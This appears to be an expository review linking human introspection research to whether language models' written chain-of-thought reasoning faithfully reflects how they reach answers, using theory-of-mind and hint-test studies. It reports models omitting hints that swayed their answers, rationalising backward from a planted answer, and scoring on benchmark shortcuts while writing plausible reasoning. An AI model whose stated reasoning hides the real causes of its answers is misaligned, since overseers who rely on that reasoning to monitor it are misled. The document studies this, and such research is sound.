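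Some people justified the switched choice with features that only the face they had rejected had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde, so those features can't have been why they chose as they did. Others gave reasons that fitted only the face they had chosen, as when someone praised the smile of a woman who looked solemn in the photograph they were shown after the switch. Many reasons were too general to assign to either face, so the share of definite confabulations is smaller than the share of switches that people missed.

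Raters who did not know which choices were real found no difference in emotion, detail or confidence between the reasons people gave for real choices and those they gave for false ones. *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2006) reported that an analysis of the wording also found very few differences. A reader therefore couldn't tell the true accounts from the false ones by how convincing they sounded. But two kinds of report can sound alike even when only one draws on a memory of the choice, so these findings don't establish that the reasons people gave for their real choices were confabulated too, which Johansson and colleagues raise as a radical possibility.

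Finding one stranger's face slightly more attractive than another's is also a weak preference, which probably matters. *People confabulate with high confidence when their decisions are supported by weak internal variables* (2021) links confident confabulation to decisions that had little internal support.

### Why an outsider would give the same reason

Nisbett and Wilson propose that people usually explain a judgement by asking what would plausibly cause such a judgement, rather than by remembering how they made it. People answer that question from theories they share with the rest of their culture. Someone who says they enjoyed a party because of the people there may only have considered why people in general enjoy parties. Nisbett and Wilson suggest that the only private information such a person needs is a quick check that the people they most dislike weren't there.

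This account explains why the reasons sound sensible. The weave of a stocking, unlike its place on a table, is a good reason to like it. The account also implies that people will often be right, because shared theories are often right. We can test the account by asking outsiders, who know the situation but did not make the judgement, what they think would have influenced it. If people are only applying shared theories, the outsiders should give the same reasons and be just as accurate.

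Nisbett and Nancy Bellows ran this test with a fictional job application. Women read a long file about a woman applying to be a counsellor at a crisis centre. The researchers varied five facts: whether the file described her as attractive, whether she had an excellent academic record, whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, whether she had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers rated the applicant in four ways and said how much each fact had influenced each rating. Outsiders who had not seen the file read a one-line summary of each fact and predicted how it would influence their own judgement. The table gives the correlations between the average answers, where 1 means two sets of answers rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated.

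| Rating | Readers' reports and outsiders' predictions | Readers' reports and actual effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy towards clients | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

The readers agreed closely with the outsiders on every judgement, but their reports were accurate only for intelligence, where our culture is fairly clear about what ought to count. The outsiders were just as accurate about intelligence, with a correlation of 0.98. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that a correct report is not enough to show that people are aware of what influenced them, and that it should also be more accurate than an outsider's.

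The low correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, since each comes from only five facts. If we treat those facts as a random sample, a correlation of 0.11 is compatible with a true value from about −0.86 to 0.90. Averaging across readers can also hide what individuals know. If the spilled coffee raised half the readers' opinions of the applicant and lowered the other half's equally, its average effect would be zero, even if every reader could say exactly how it had affected their own opinion.

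*Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) also argues that the comparison is confounded, because participants can give the same answers as outsiders and still have access to their own thought processes. Suppose a reader noticed that the academic record raised her opinion of the applicant's intelligence. An outsider would guess the same thing, so their answers would match even though only the reader had observed the effect. Doing better than an outsider is therefore evidence that a person has some private information, but doing equally well doesn't show whether she has any.

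### When people's reports are accurate

Ericsson and Simon's *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) offers a theory of when to trust what people say about their thinking. On their account, people can report the information they are attending to because it is in short-term memory. They can also report it shortly afterwards if they have stored it and the question helps them retrieve it. If they never attended to the information, they have to infer an answer. Well-practised processes such as recognising a face leave only their result in memory, so people can report little about how they reached it.

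The theory fits one of Nisbett and Wilson's own examples. In 1931, Norman Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. When they were stuck, Maier casually set one cord swinging, and most soon thought of making a pendulum. Fewer than a third mentioned this hint when they explained how they got the idea. Ericsson and Simon point out that everyone who left it out had described the solution as arriving in a single step. Another of Maier's findings is harder for the theory to explain. Some people had first seen a useless hint, a weight twirling on a cord, and all of them said that this had helped and that the swinging cord had not.

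Ericsson and Simon also object to the questions in many of the studies that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed. In some, researchers asked people why they had accepted more electric shock than average. Nobody could answer that by remembering their thoughts, because they had not been comparing themselves with other participants. In other studies, researchers asked how people would have reacted under different conditions, or asked their questions too long after the event.

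Reports made during a task can be very consistent with behaviour. In a card-sorting experiment from 1963, people stated a rule on each trial and then placed a card. They put it where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials. But people may have followed a rule because they had announced it, so this doesn't show that they would have used the same rule without stating it.

If Ericsson and Simon are right, how well adults can explain their answers to false-belief questions should depend on how hard the question is. Most adults probably see at once that Sally will look in the basket, and would have to infer why they thought so. Working out where Oliver thinks Chloe thinks Lily will look takes several deliberate steps, and a person could report at least some of them.

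According to PhilArchive's summary of their 1978 reply, Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected that Nisbett and Wilson had used inappropriate statistical tests and had stated their claim in a form that no evidence could refute. If a wrong report shows that people lack access and a right one shows only that they hold a good theory, it is hard to see what would count as evidence of access. Nisbett and Wilson's outsider comparison at least partly answers this, because reporting more accurately than an outsider would count. Smith and Miller also reanalysed the job-application data and found evidence that readers did have some access to what had influenced them. Peter White, who published critiques in 1980 and 1988, distinguished having access to a process from reporting its causes accurately. An outsider can be accurate without access, and a person with access may forget or misdescribe what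 happened.

Ben Newell and David Shanks reviewed research on unconscious influences in 2014 and concluded that psychologists had exaggerated them, largely because they had tested awareness badly. In the stockings study, for example, shoppers may have looked at each pair from left to right and kept preferring the latest one so long as it seemed no worse than the one before. Position would then have influenced the choice only indirectly, by deciding which pair they saw last, and they would have been right to deny choosing a pair for its position. Nisbett and Wilson had suggested a similar explanation, that shoppers habitually hold off on choosing the first things they see. But shoppers who praised the weave of one pair over another were still wrong, since the pairs were identical.

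Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the switched-faces experiment in 2013. For some choices, a trained interviewer helped people recall in detail how they had chosen. People detected 80% of the switches after this help, compared with about a third without it. The interview clearly helped them remember which face they had picked. This doesn't show that they remembered why, because going over a choice at length might fix it in memory even if the reasons given were invented.

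The best recent evidence that these reports can be accurate comes from *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), which reports five studies with 1,144 participants in total. In the first three, each person made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films to watch. Each option had nine attributes, such as the size of a home or the quality of a film's plot. The researchers fitted mathematical models to each person's choices to estimate how much weight that person had given each attribute, and compared these estimates with the weights the person reported. The average correlation between the two was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films.

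About half the people choosing homes had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report. Without them and the few film choosers who did the same, the correlations were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. Only 40% of participants weighed all the attributes and added them together, as earlier research had assumed everyone does. The others used simplifying rules, which they reported less accurately. People who used a given rule were about twice as likely to report using it as people who did not.

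Morris and colleagues also ran a demanding version of the outsider comparison. They showed observers all of another person's choices and paid them for accurately working out how that person had decided. The people who had made the choices were still more accurate. This is good evidence of private knowledge, but some of that knowledge could be about long-standing tastes. Someone who has always hated traffic noise can report giving it a lot of weight without having noticed how they made these particular choices. Nisbett and Wilson had suggested controlling for this by asking people what weights they will use before they see the options.

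These results are compatible with the stocking experiment. Morris and colleagues' participants saw every attribute listed 100 times, and all were sensible reasons for a choice. Nisbett and Wilson expected people to report their reasons accurately under those conditions, though no better than outsiders could. People seem to be much worse at reporting influences they would never have thought of as reasons.

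### From people to language models

In an appendix to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) compare a model's written reasoning to the plausible but inaccurate explanations that Nisbett and Wilson collected, and to the split-brain patients' "interpreter". Brains and language models both do many things in parallel, but an explanation has to present one thing after another, so it may leave much out. Barez and colleagues call parts of this analogy speculative and caution against assuming that models think like people.

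The human experiments show that a plausible reason need not be a faithful one, and this still applies to language models because it doesn't depend on their resembling human minds. The outsider comparison also applies for that reason, and researchers have adapted it to test whether a model's explanations help people predict its answers.

The causes of error may be quite different in people and language models. People forget, and a few seconds of distraction can clear what was in short-term memory. A language model that writes a reason straight after its answer can still draw on the whole story, the answer and the results of its internal calculations up to that point. It may not use those results when it writes the reason, but it hasn't lost them the way a person would.

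Training on human text gives models an extra source of error when they explain their own judgements. The shared theories a model learns from that text are about people, and may be false of the model even when they are true of people. Barez and colleagues recount an experiment in which the model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by a kind of rough lookup. When asked how it got the answer, it described carrying digits, as children learn to do at school.

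The split-brain comparison is the weakest part of the analogy, because the patient's speaking hemisphere could not have known about the snow. A language model produces both the prediction and the reason with the same undivided network, so how much the reason reflects the prediction's causes is an empirical question.

Language models can report what guided their choices fairly well in at least one kind of case. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained models to choose between options such as flats according to randomly generated weights on five attributes, then asked the models how much weight they gave each attribute. The reported weights correlated with the ones that actually guided the choices, and training the models on examples of accurate reports made them more accurate about new kinds of choice. Because the weights were random, the models could not have inferred them from common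 ideas about what people want in a flat. But a model that can report a recently learned preference may still be unable to report how it predicted another agent's false belief.

The human studies leave a similar gap, since most of them concern people's own choices and preferences. There is no correct face to prefer, so someone handed the photograph they didn't choose can easily find something to like about it. Sally's story does have a right answer, so a person who said "basket" and heard the experimenter repeat it as "box" would be much more likely to object.

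Predicting Sally's search is more like judging the applicant's intelligence, because people generally agree on what should matter. An adult who says "because she did not see it moved" may well be right about their own reasoning. But an outsider who had read the story would give the same explanation, so comparing the two could not show whether the adult had any private knowledge of that reasoning. The comparison would be more informative if the prediction depended on something an outsider would not guess, such as a habit of naming whichever container the story mentioned first.

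## Scoring the reasoning that models write about false-belief stories

In many studies of language models, researchers have a model write out its reasoning about a story, score that reasoning separately from the answer, and check whether good reasoning goes with right answers. If it does, the model may be getting its answers from the reasoning. But the same pattern could arise in other ways, and some models answer correctly after writing almost nothing.

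### Marking a belief sentence by sentence

Nickel, Schrewe and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Artificial Theory of Mind*, marked models' reasoning against a detailed key. They built 1,088 questions from seven basic scenarios, each with an ordinary version and up to ten altered ones. In one alteration the container is transparent, in another the character can't read the label, and in another a known trickster says what is inside. For every story, the researchers wrote down what the character believes after each sentence. Here is the key for an ordinary story about a character called Esther:

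| Sentence | What Esther believes is in the bag |
|---|---|
| Esther finds an opaque paper bag she has never seen before | Unknown |
| The bag contains sweets, not vegetables | Unknown |
| The label says "vegetables" | Unknown |
| Esther does not open the bag | Unknown |
| She reads the label | Vegetables |

A model had to list Esther's belief after each sentence and then answer the question. Its list counted as correct if it followed the answer key step by step and ended with the right belief, though it could skip repetitions. If a model wrote "sweets" after the second sentence, its list would be marked wrong because Esther doesn't yet know what the bag contains, even if the model finished with the right answer, "vegetables".

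The six models came out in 2023 or 2024. Nickel and colleagues left out newer models that learned to reason through reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful outputs), because the format of those models' reasoning is hard to control.

When models wrote out the beliefs, their average accuracy rose from 67% to 90% on the ordinary false-belief questions, but only from 50% to 54% across all the false-belief questions. It fell on some altered stories. For example, it dropped from 38% to 26% on stories like the one where Esther has to work out what is in a gift box from what her parents know about her tastes.

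### What a correlation can establish

Nickel and colleagues measure faithfulness by how closely correct reasoning goes with correct answers. They use the phi coefficient, which is 1 if the two always go together and 0 if they are unrelated. Suppose a model reads 100 stories, with these invented results:

| | Answer right | Answer wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning right | 60 | 10 | 70 |
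| Reasoning wrong | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

To find phi, we multiply the two cells where reasoning and answer agree, subtract the product of the two cells where they disagree, and divide by the square root of the product of the four totals:

phi = (60 × 20 − 10 × 10) ÷ √(70 × 30 × 70 × 30) = 1,100 ÷ 2,100 ≈ 0.52

The real phi values were 0.58 for Llama 3, 0.55 for Llama 2, 0.49 for DBRX, 0.43 for Mixtral, 0.34 for Vicuna and 0.31 for Yi. Nickel and colleagues had set 0.4 as the minimum for calling a model faithful, so Vicuna and Yi fall below it, although the paper concludes that the models are mostly faithful. The published p-values imply about 130 answers per model, so each phi would be uncertain by roughly ±0.15. On that estimate, only the two Llama models are clearly above the threshold, and none is clearly below it.

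Nickel and colleagues take a strong correlation to suggest that the reasoning helps cause the answer. They infer that the models generally aren't making up reasoning to justify a guess they had already made. The correlation can't establish this, because something else could make both the reasoning and the answer right or wrong together.

Story difficulty could explain the correlation between correct reasoning and correct answers. Suppose that 70 of the 100 invented stories are ordinary and 30 are unusual. On an ordinary story, the model has a 92% chance of reasoning correctly and, independently, a 92% chance of answering correctly. On an unusual story, both chances are 19%. We would expect both to be right in about 59 ordinary stories (70 × 0.92 × 0.92) and one unusual story, and both to be wrong in about 20 stories, nearly all unusual. Only the reasoning would be right in about ten stories,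 and only the answer in another ten. These counts match the table, so phi is again about 0.52, even though the reasoning has no effect on the answer.

The real stories did vary this much in difficulty. With written reasoning, average accuracy ranged from 90% on the ordinary false-belief questions to 24% on stories that put an object on a container instead of in it. We could remove much of this effect by calculating phi separately for each kind of story, but each model answered at most 14 false-belief questions of any one kind.

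The scoring also creates some of the correlation between correct lists and correct answers. Esther's final belief is normally the answer to the question, so any list that counts as correct ends with the right answer. A model that copied its last line would answer correctly every time its list was correct. Its answer would then depend only on that line, and the earlier lines, which record what Esther has and hasn't read, might have made no difference.

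A shortcut that a model accurately reports can lower phi. For example, a model might answer with the word on the label and write "vegetables" in its list as soon as the label appears. Its answer is right, but its list is wrong because Esther hasn't read the label yet. The case counts as a mismatch, even though the list may accurately record how the model reached its answer. Phi is undefined for a model that gets everything right, because the formula divides zero by zero.

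Nickel and colleagues also found that Mixtral's accuracy improved when it wrote out beliefs, even when those beliefs were wrong. They call this a placebo effect and found it in none of the other five models. The effect suggests that the reasoning did not cause Mixtral's improvement.

### Training on questions with a known shortcut

If researchers know that a set of questions has a shortcut, they can train a model on that set and see how its reasoning changes. In *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026) began by searching eight sets of theory-of-mind questions for shortcuts. They asked a language model to suggest crude rules, turned each rule into a short program, and ran it on questions the model hadn't seen. They also looked for telltale wording in the answer options. They found serious shortcuts in four of the eight sets.

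The worst was Hi-ToM, the set of object-moving stories that Lu and colleagues also used. Answering with the place where the object was when the outermost character left gets 95% of its questions right. In "where does Oliver think Chloe thinks Lily thinks Avery thinks the tangerine is?", the outermost character is Oliver. The tangerine is in the blue pantry when Oliver first leaves the playroom, so this rule gives the right answer without using any information about Chloe, Lily or Avery.

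The rule scores 99% on questions with three or four nested beliefs. The model that Zhong and colleagues trained on Hi-ToM also did better on these questions (over 95%) than on questions with one or two (89.5%). A model that worked through the beliefs one at a time should do worse on questions with more nested beliefs.

ExploreToM, another of the four sets, has different shortcuts. More than half of its questions are about a room, and the answer is nearly always the only room the story mentions or emphasises. For questions about containers, the last container mentioned is right 72% of the time. Together with a third rule, which picks the first container mentioned, these shortcuts answer 91% of the whole set correctly.

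Zhong and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 on ExploreToM. After reinforcement learning with written reasoning, its accuracy rose from 62% to 94% on ExploreToM but fell from 44% to 35% on Hi-ToM. Two other versions learned to answer without writing reasoning, and their final scores were within two percentage points of the first version's on both sets.

The drop on Hi-ToM suggests that the model had learned something specific to ExploreToM. We can't use the drop to judge how well the model could track beliefs, because Hi-ToM has its own shortcut. We also don't know that the model learned those three rules. The model scored slightly higher than the rules did, so it had probably learned something else as well.

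Zhong and colleagues then had stronger language models score the reasoning out of ten. The table gives the scores before and after training on ExploreToM and on OpenToM and ToMATO, two sets in which the search had found no shortcut.

| Training set | Logical consistency | "Faithfulness" | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploreToM (shortcuts) | 4.5 → 1.0 | 3.2 → 9.8 | 8.0 → 8.2 |
| OpenToM (none found) | 4.2 → 8.3 | 2.2 → 9.4 | 8.0 → 6.5 |
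| ToMATO (none found) | 5.4 → 8.8 | 4.1 → 9.5 | 7.6 → 7.0 |

The judges were told to score "faithfulness" by whether the reasoning fitted the story and the question without inventing events. This differs from the faithfulness discussed so far, because the judges had no information about how the model had reached its answer. After training on ExploreToM, the model wrote only a few words, which left little room for invention, and Zhong and colleagues call the high score meaningless in this case. The score was just as high after training on the sets without known shortcuts, so it can't be used to distinguish the two kinds of training.

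Logical consistency scores did differ between them, but a score of 1.0 is hard to interpret. Very short reasoning can't easily contradict itself, so the judges were probably marking it down for containing hardly any reasoning rather than for reasoning badly. However, one example that Zhong and colleagues give from a model trained on shortcut data does contain a clear error. The question is what Nathan thinks Emma thinks Jack thinks about some beans. The model's reasoning works through what Jack saw and then attributes the conclusion to all three, without considering what Nathan or Emma knew about Jack.

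On the two sets without known shortcuts, writing out the reasoning helped. Models trained to reason before answering scored 89% on OpenToM and 90% on ToMATO, against 79% and 87% for models trained similarly but without reasoning. Zhong and colleagues suggest that Lu and colleagues found no such benefit because they used sets with shortcuts. This seems plausible, although Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that their search may have missed some shortcuts in the sets they kept.

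### Right answers from models that write very little

Lu and colleagues also trained versions of Qwen2.5, and the effect of training on the reasoning depended on the model's size. They print what four of the trained models wrote about one story. Five characters are in a room with a tomato in a red envelope. Ella leaves before anyone touches it. Three of the others then move it in turn, each leaving afterwards. Benjamin, who leaves without moving it, later tells Ella in private that it is in the blue bathtub. The models have to answer where Gracie thinks William thinks Benjamin thinks Ella thinks the tomato is.

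The answer is the red envelope. Everyone saw Ella leave while the tomato was there, and Gracie has no reason to think William knows about the private conversation.

| Model size (parameters) | What the model wrote as its reasoning | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | A long, repetitive account of who left when and what they had seen | Red envelope |
| 3 billion | A short account that wrongly has Benjamin last seeing the tomato in the envelope | Red envelope |
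| 1.5 billion | One sentence, saying that Gracie thinks Ella thinks it is in the blue bathtub | Blue bathtub |
| 0.5 billion | "reasoning process here", copied from its instructions | Red envelope |

Training had raised the smallest model's accuracy on questions with four nested beliefs from 24% to 86%, so its answer here wasn't just luck. Lu and colleagues describe a "reasoning collapse" in the two smallest models, which often just repeated the answer or copied the layout of their instructions. The smallest model evidently had some way of answering these questions, but it didn't use the Hi-ToM rule here. That rule would have given the wrong answer, because Gracie, the outermost character, left the tomato in a red bucket.

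Lu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 score the models' written reasoning on these questions for coherence and for accuracy about the story, then combined the two scores into one between 0 and 1. The 7-billion-parameter model here is a version built to handle longer texts.

| Model | Quality of reasoning | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3 | 0.83 | 59% |
| GPT-4o | 0.73 | 46% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion, after training | 0.72 | 95% |
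| Qwen2.5, 3 billion, after training | 0.60 | 88% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.53 | 31% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion, before training | 0.52 | 18% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion, before training | 0.42 | 28% |

Training improved both the reasoning and the answers of the two Qwen models. Across different models, though, the quality of the reasoning was a poor guide to accuracy. GPT-4o and the trained 7-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote reasoning of almost equal quality, yet the Qwen model got twice as many answers right. The 3-billion-parameter model wrote worse reasoning than DeepSeek-v3, but its accuracy was 29 percentage points higher. These results are more surprising because GPT-4.1, which graded the reasoning, had the correct answer, and we would expect it to give lower marks to reasoning that reached a wrong one. Training apparently gave the Qwen models a way of answering that their written reasoning doesn't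 fully show, perhaps a shortcut or familiarity with how these stories work.

To test whether the reasoning contained useful information, both teams also gave it to another model. Lu and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the trained 7-billion-parameter model's reasoning, and its accuracy on questions with four nested beliefs rose from 31% to 92%. When they removed the last sentence, which often states the answer, GPT-4o-mini still scored 77%. With the 3-billion-parameter model's reasoning, it scored 76% with the last sentence and 56% without it. Zhong and colleagues gave an untrained Qwen model the reasoning of a trained one, without its final answer, and accuracy on OpenToM rose from 46% to 75%.

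So the larger models' reasoning had real content, but this doesn't show that the models used it to make their predictions. Removing the last sentence of the reasoning also may not remove the answer. In the tomato example, the 7-billion-parameter model had already written three times that Ella thinks the tomato is in the red envelope.

### Asking where a belief came from

When adults explained a false belief to Fabricius and colleagues, nearly all mentioned where it had come from. Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues (2026), in *OmniToM*, tested whether language models can identify where a belief came from. They took 895 short stories and listed 22,343 statements about what happens in them and what the characters believe. For each statement, a model had to choose a source: narration, perception, memory, testimony, inference, imagination or unknown. It also had to supply six other labels, including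 one for whether the information is private, shared or public.

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best of the ten models at identifying sources. It was right 87% of the time, and 93% on the false-belief stories. Llama 3.1 8B was the worst at 55%, well above the 34% that a model would get by always choosing the most common source. The models were worse at identifying who had access to the information, scoring between 56% and 75%. Always giving the most common answer would score 50%.

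Some of these errors may be in the answer key, because another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote it. Its labels matched human labels 94% of the time on a sample of 21 stories.

Bawatneh and colleagues also had nine of the models list the beliefs in each story themselves and, separately, answer ordinary questions about the same stories. Gemma 3 27B came second at listing beliefs and last at answering questions. Sometimes a model answered every question about a story correctly but listed a character as knowing about an event that had happened while the character was away.

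The explanation "she did not see it moved" is supposed to rule out that mistake. If the models' answers had depended on the beliefs they listed, we wouldn't expect them to make this mistake and still get every answer right. But the models did the two tasks in separate runs, and may have processed the story differently in each. A correct label doesn't settle the main question either, because a model can correctly label Sally's belief as coming from perception and memory and still have predicted her search in some other way.

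### When bad reasoning exposes a shortcut

When a model gives a right answer with bad reasoning, the mismatch is most revealing if the reasoning supports a different answer. If a model writes that Sally watched the marble go into the box and then answers "basket", it evidently didn't get its answer from that sentence. Zhong and colleagues found the opposite mismatch when three doctoral students examined the mistakes of models trained on OpenToM and ToMATO. In about 15% of them, the model reasoned correctly but picked the wrong option. Since these models got only about a tenth of the questions wrong, such cases would be under 2% of all their answers.

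When the smallest Qwen model writes only "reasoning process here", those words can't have given it any information about the tomato. But it might still have kept track of what each character saw without writing it down. To conclude that a model used a shortcut, we need further evidence, such as a sharp drop in accuracy on stories where the shortcut fails, or better results with four nested beliefs than with one.

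False reasoning that leads to the right answer is harder to interpret. In another of Lu and colleagues' examples, Emily moves a pumpkin from a basket to a bottle after Ava has left, and the question is where Emily thinks Ava will look. The 3-billion model correctly answered "basket", but on the grounds that there were "no other mentions" of the pumpkin being moved. If the pumpkin had stayed in the basket, "basket" would still be the right answer, so the model may have followed its stated reasoning and been right by luck. In that case, its explanation is faithful and shows that the model overlooked the move. We would then expect the same model to say "basket" even if Ava had watched Emily move the pumpkin.

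A model can reason badly and still name the right container by luck, especially when there are few to choose from. With two containers, a model whose reasoning went wrong at random would still be right half the time, so one such case is little evidence that the model got its answer some other way. But if a model reasoned badly and was still nearly always right in stories with five or six containers, it would have to be getting its answers some other way.

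A model that uses a shortcut may still write good reasoning, so good reasoning can't rule out a shortcut. In the earlier illustration, an undecided reader who saw the standard reason ended up only 51% confident that the model tracks evidence. A bad reason can be stronger evidence. In the same illustration, a shortcut model fails to write the standard reason 10% of the time, compared with 5% for a model that tracks evidence, so an undecided reader who sees one bad reason should be 67% confident that the model uses a shortcut.

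Models can also recognise the test. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) reports that they sometimes write "this is a classic example of a false belief test" in their reasoning. A model that recognises the test may recall the usual answer and the usual reason together, though it could also still think the story through, as a psychology student might. In one example, a model wrote that a label can influence a belief "even when it contradicts one's own recent actions". People generally trust what they have just done over a label, so the model seems to have applied the usual explanation to a story it didn't fit.

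How much we can learn from good reasoning also depends on what the training rewarded. Zhong and colleagues, like Lu and colleagues, did not reward the quality of the reasoning, so a small model could write less without lowering its reward. If a judge's score had been part of the reward, the same model might have learned to write a convincing account of what each character saw while still getting its answers from a rule. A judge who saw only the text would then have scored the reasoning highly, unable to tell how the model got its answers.

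## Whether the written reasoning produces the answer

A model can write good reasoning and answer correctly without using that reasoning, so researchers also run tests that change the prompt or the reasoning. Suppose a model reads Sally's story, writes that she was outside when Anne moved the marble, and answers "basket". In one kind of test, the researcher adds a hint to the prompt, such as "a psychologist thinks the answer is the box". If the model switches to "box", the researcher checks whether its reasoning mentions the hint. In the other kind, the researcher edits the model's reasoning, either deleting the sentence about Sally being outside or changing it to say that she watched, and checks whether the answer changes.

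A hint test can show that the reasoning leaves out something that affected the answer, and altering the reasoning can show that the answer didn't depend on it. Researchers have mostly run these tests on science, arithmetic and general-knowledge questions, and in 2026 they disagreed about what the results mean.

### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Miles Turpin and colleagues ran the best-known early hint test in 2023. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions in prompts where the right option always came in the same position. By Barez and colleagues' account, the models often chose the option in that position, and accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of tasks. The models' explanations contained only arguments for the chosen option, with no mention of its position, much as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers never mentioned where the stockings lay.

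Newer reasoning models learn to write long chains of thought before they answer. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two of them by putting an answer in the prompt as a hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

A model can also write its reasoning to fit a hint. Barez and colleagues describe a trigonometry problem that came with the hint "the answer is 4". The model wrote several steps that led to 4, including a cosine of 0.8. An analysis of its internal calculations indicated that it had started from 4 and chosen 0.8 to reach it. Someone who read only the written steps would have taken them for an ordinary but mistaken calculation.

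Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for similar behaviour in questions without planted answers, since real questions seldom have them. They wrote 4,834 pairs of questions of the form "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", and asked each question ten times in separate runs. A model that says "no" to both questions in a pair must be wrong about one.

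For example, when asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash nearly always answered "no". Its written reasoning correctly placed India in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it still answered "no" 63% of the time. One of these answers included the claim that "south of" isn't meaningful for places on different continents.

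Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair as unfaithful if the model was much less accurate on one question than on the other, and its errors matched a general bias towards "yes" or "no" on questions of that type. The rate was 13% for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking. These rates don't contradict the Anthropic study, because a hint test starts with cases where the hint has already swayed the answer, whereas these are percentages of all pairs and cover only one kind of bias.

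It is also uncertain whether the reasoning leads to the answer. Changing the order of the question might change which facts a model recalls, and those facts might then determine its answer. Arcuschin and colleagues think it more likely that the models lean towards an answer first, partly because the researchers could detect some of the bias in the models' internal states before the reasoning began.

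### Whether an omission makes the reasoning unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, accept that models leave out hints but argue that this alone doesn't make the reasoning unfaithful. Any short explanation of a huge calculation has to leave something out. The text might omit the hint and still correctly describe other things the answer depended on.

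In one study, when a hint changed the answers of three small models, at least 80% of the reasoning texts didn't mention it, which matches earlier results. Replacing each of those texts with three dots changed the answer in over 20% of cases in many of the study's experiments, and in 60% of cases in one. So the models were using at least some of the reasoning that the hint test had marked as unfaithful.

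Their most informative experiment separates two ways a hint could act. It could influence the answer directly, or it could change the reasoning, which then changes the answer. In Sally's case, let the old reasoning be what the model writes without the hint, and the new reasoning what it writes with the hint but without mentioning it. Then:

direct effect = P("box" with the hint and the old reasoning) − P("box" with no hint and the old reasoning)

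indirect effect = P("box" with no hint and the new reasoning) − P("box" with no hint and the old reasoning)

Suppose the model outputs "box" 5% of the time with the old reasoning and no hint. If adding only the hint raises this to 35%, the direct effect is 30 percentage points. If swapping in only the new reasoning raises it from 5% to 45%, the indirect effect is 40 points.

When the real hint was a professor's opinion, Zaman and Srivastava found an indirect effect for all three models on all three sets of questions. The direct effect was generally larger than the indirect effect when the hint was an answer hidden in the prompt's formatting code, and generally smaller when black squares marked the suggested option.

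This is good evidence that reasoning can affect an answer without mentioning what prompted it, but weaker evidence that the reasoning explains the answer well. Suppose the hint leads the model to write that Sally probably heard Anne moving the marble. That sentence may help produce the answer "box", but a reader would wrongly conclude that the story, rather than the hint, had led the model to that answer.

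Zaman and Srivastava also argue that models are more likely to mention a hint at least once if they have more attempts. Gemma 3 4B had a close to 90% chance of mentioning the professor's hint at least once in 16 attempts. But a model that mentioned the hint at random in only 13% of its attempts would also reach 89% (1 − 0.87¹⁶), and someone who read just one of those attempts would usually not learn about the hint.

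They reply that if mentions were luck, the chance of a mention should have grown similarly for every type of hint, but it barely grew for the other two. That could also happen if the models almost never mentioned those hints. The model that checked texts for mentions of the hint was also unreliable. Only 36% of the texts it flagged mentioned the hint, and it flagged only 31% of the texts that did. The three-dots result still held when Zaman and Srivastava limited the test to texts that contained none of the hint's words.

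The dispute is partly about what "faithful" means. Barez and colleagues say faithful reasoning must disclose all the critical causes of the answer, though it need not describe every internal calculation. A hint that changed the answer is a critical cause, so reasoning that omits it is unfaithful by their standard. They cite Zaman and Srivastava's warning that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, but respond that any notable amount is still dangerous.

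Barez and colleagues mainly argue that a model's written reasoning isn't enough, without further checks, to explain how the model reached an answer. They used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 recent papers about chain of thought, and it labeled 217 as relying on the reasoning as an account of what the model was doing. They want researchers to test that assumption and report the results, though they still think written reasoning is useful for communication and for monitoring models.

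In Sally's story, what the model left out matters more than what we call the omission. If a model answers "basket" and explains only that Sally is outside, it may have left out a small part of a correct explanation, that nobody told her about the move. But if it answered "basket" because an earlier example had the same answer, it has left out the reason for its answer, which is what we wanted to know.

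### Cutting and corrupting the reasoning

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, developed the standard ways of altering a model's written reasoning. They cut the reasoning short after each sentence and asked for an answer. The reasoning changed the final answer less than 10% of the time on two sets of school science questions and a slightly harder third set, but more than 60% of the time on algebra problems.

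Lanham and colleagues also inserted mistakes into the model's reasoning and let it continue from there. In one problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so the answer is 7.2%. The researchers changed the 24% to 20% in the model's reasoning. The model worked out 6%, which wasn't one of the options, and chose 4.67%. The question still contained the correct figure, so the reasoning clearly affected the answer.

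Two other tests ruled out some less obvious explanations. A row of dots gave the model no benefit, so the reasoning didn't help only by giving it more time to calculate. Paraphrased reasoning worked about as well as the original, so the benefit didn't come from information hidden in the model's choice of words.

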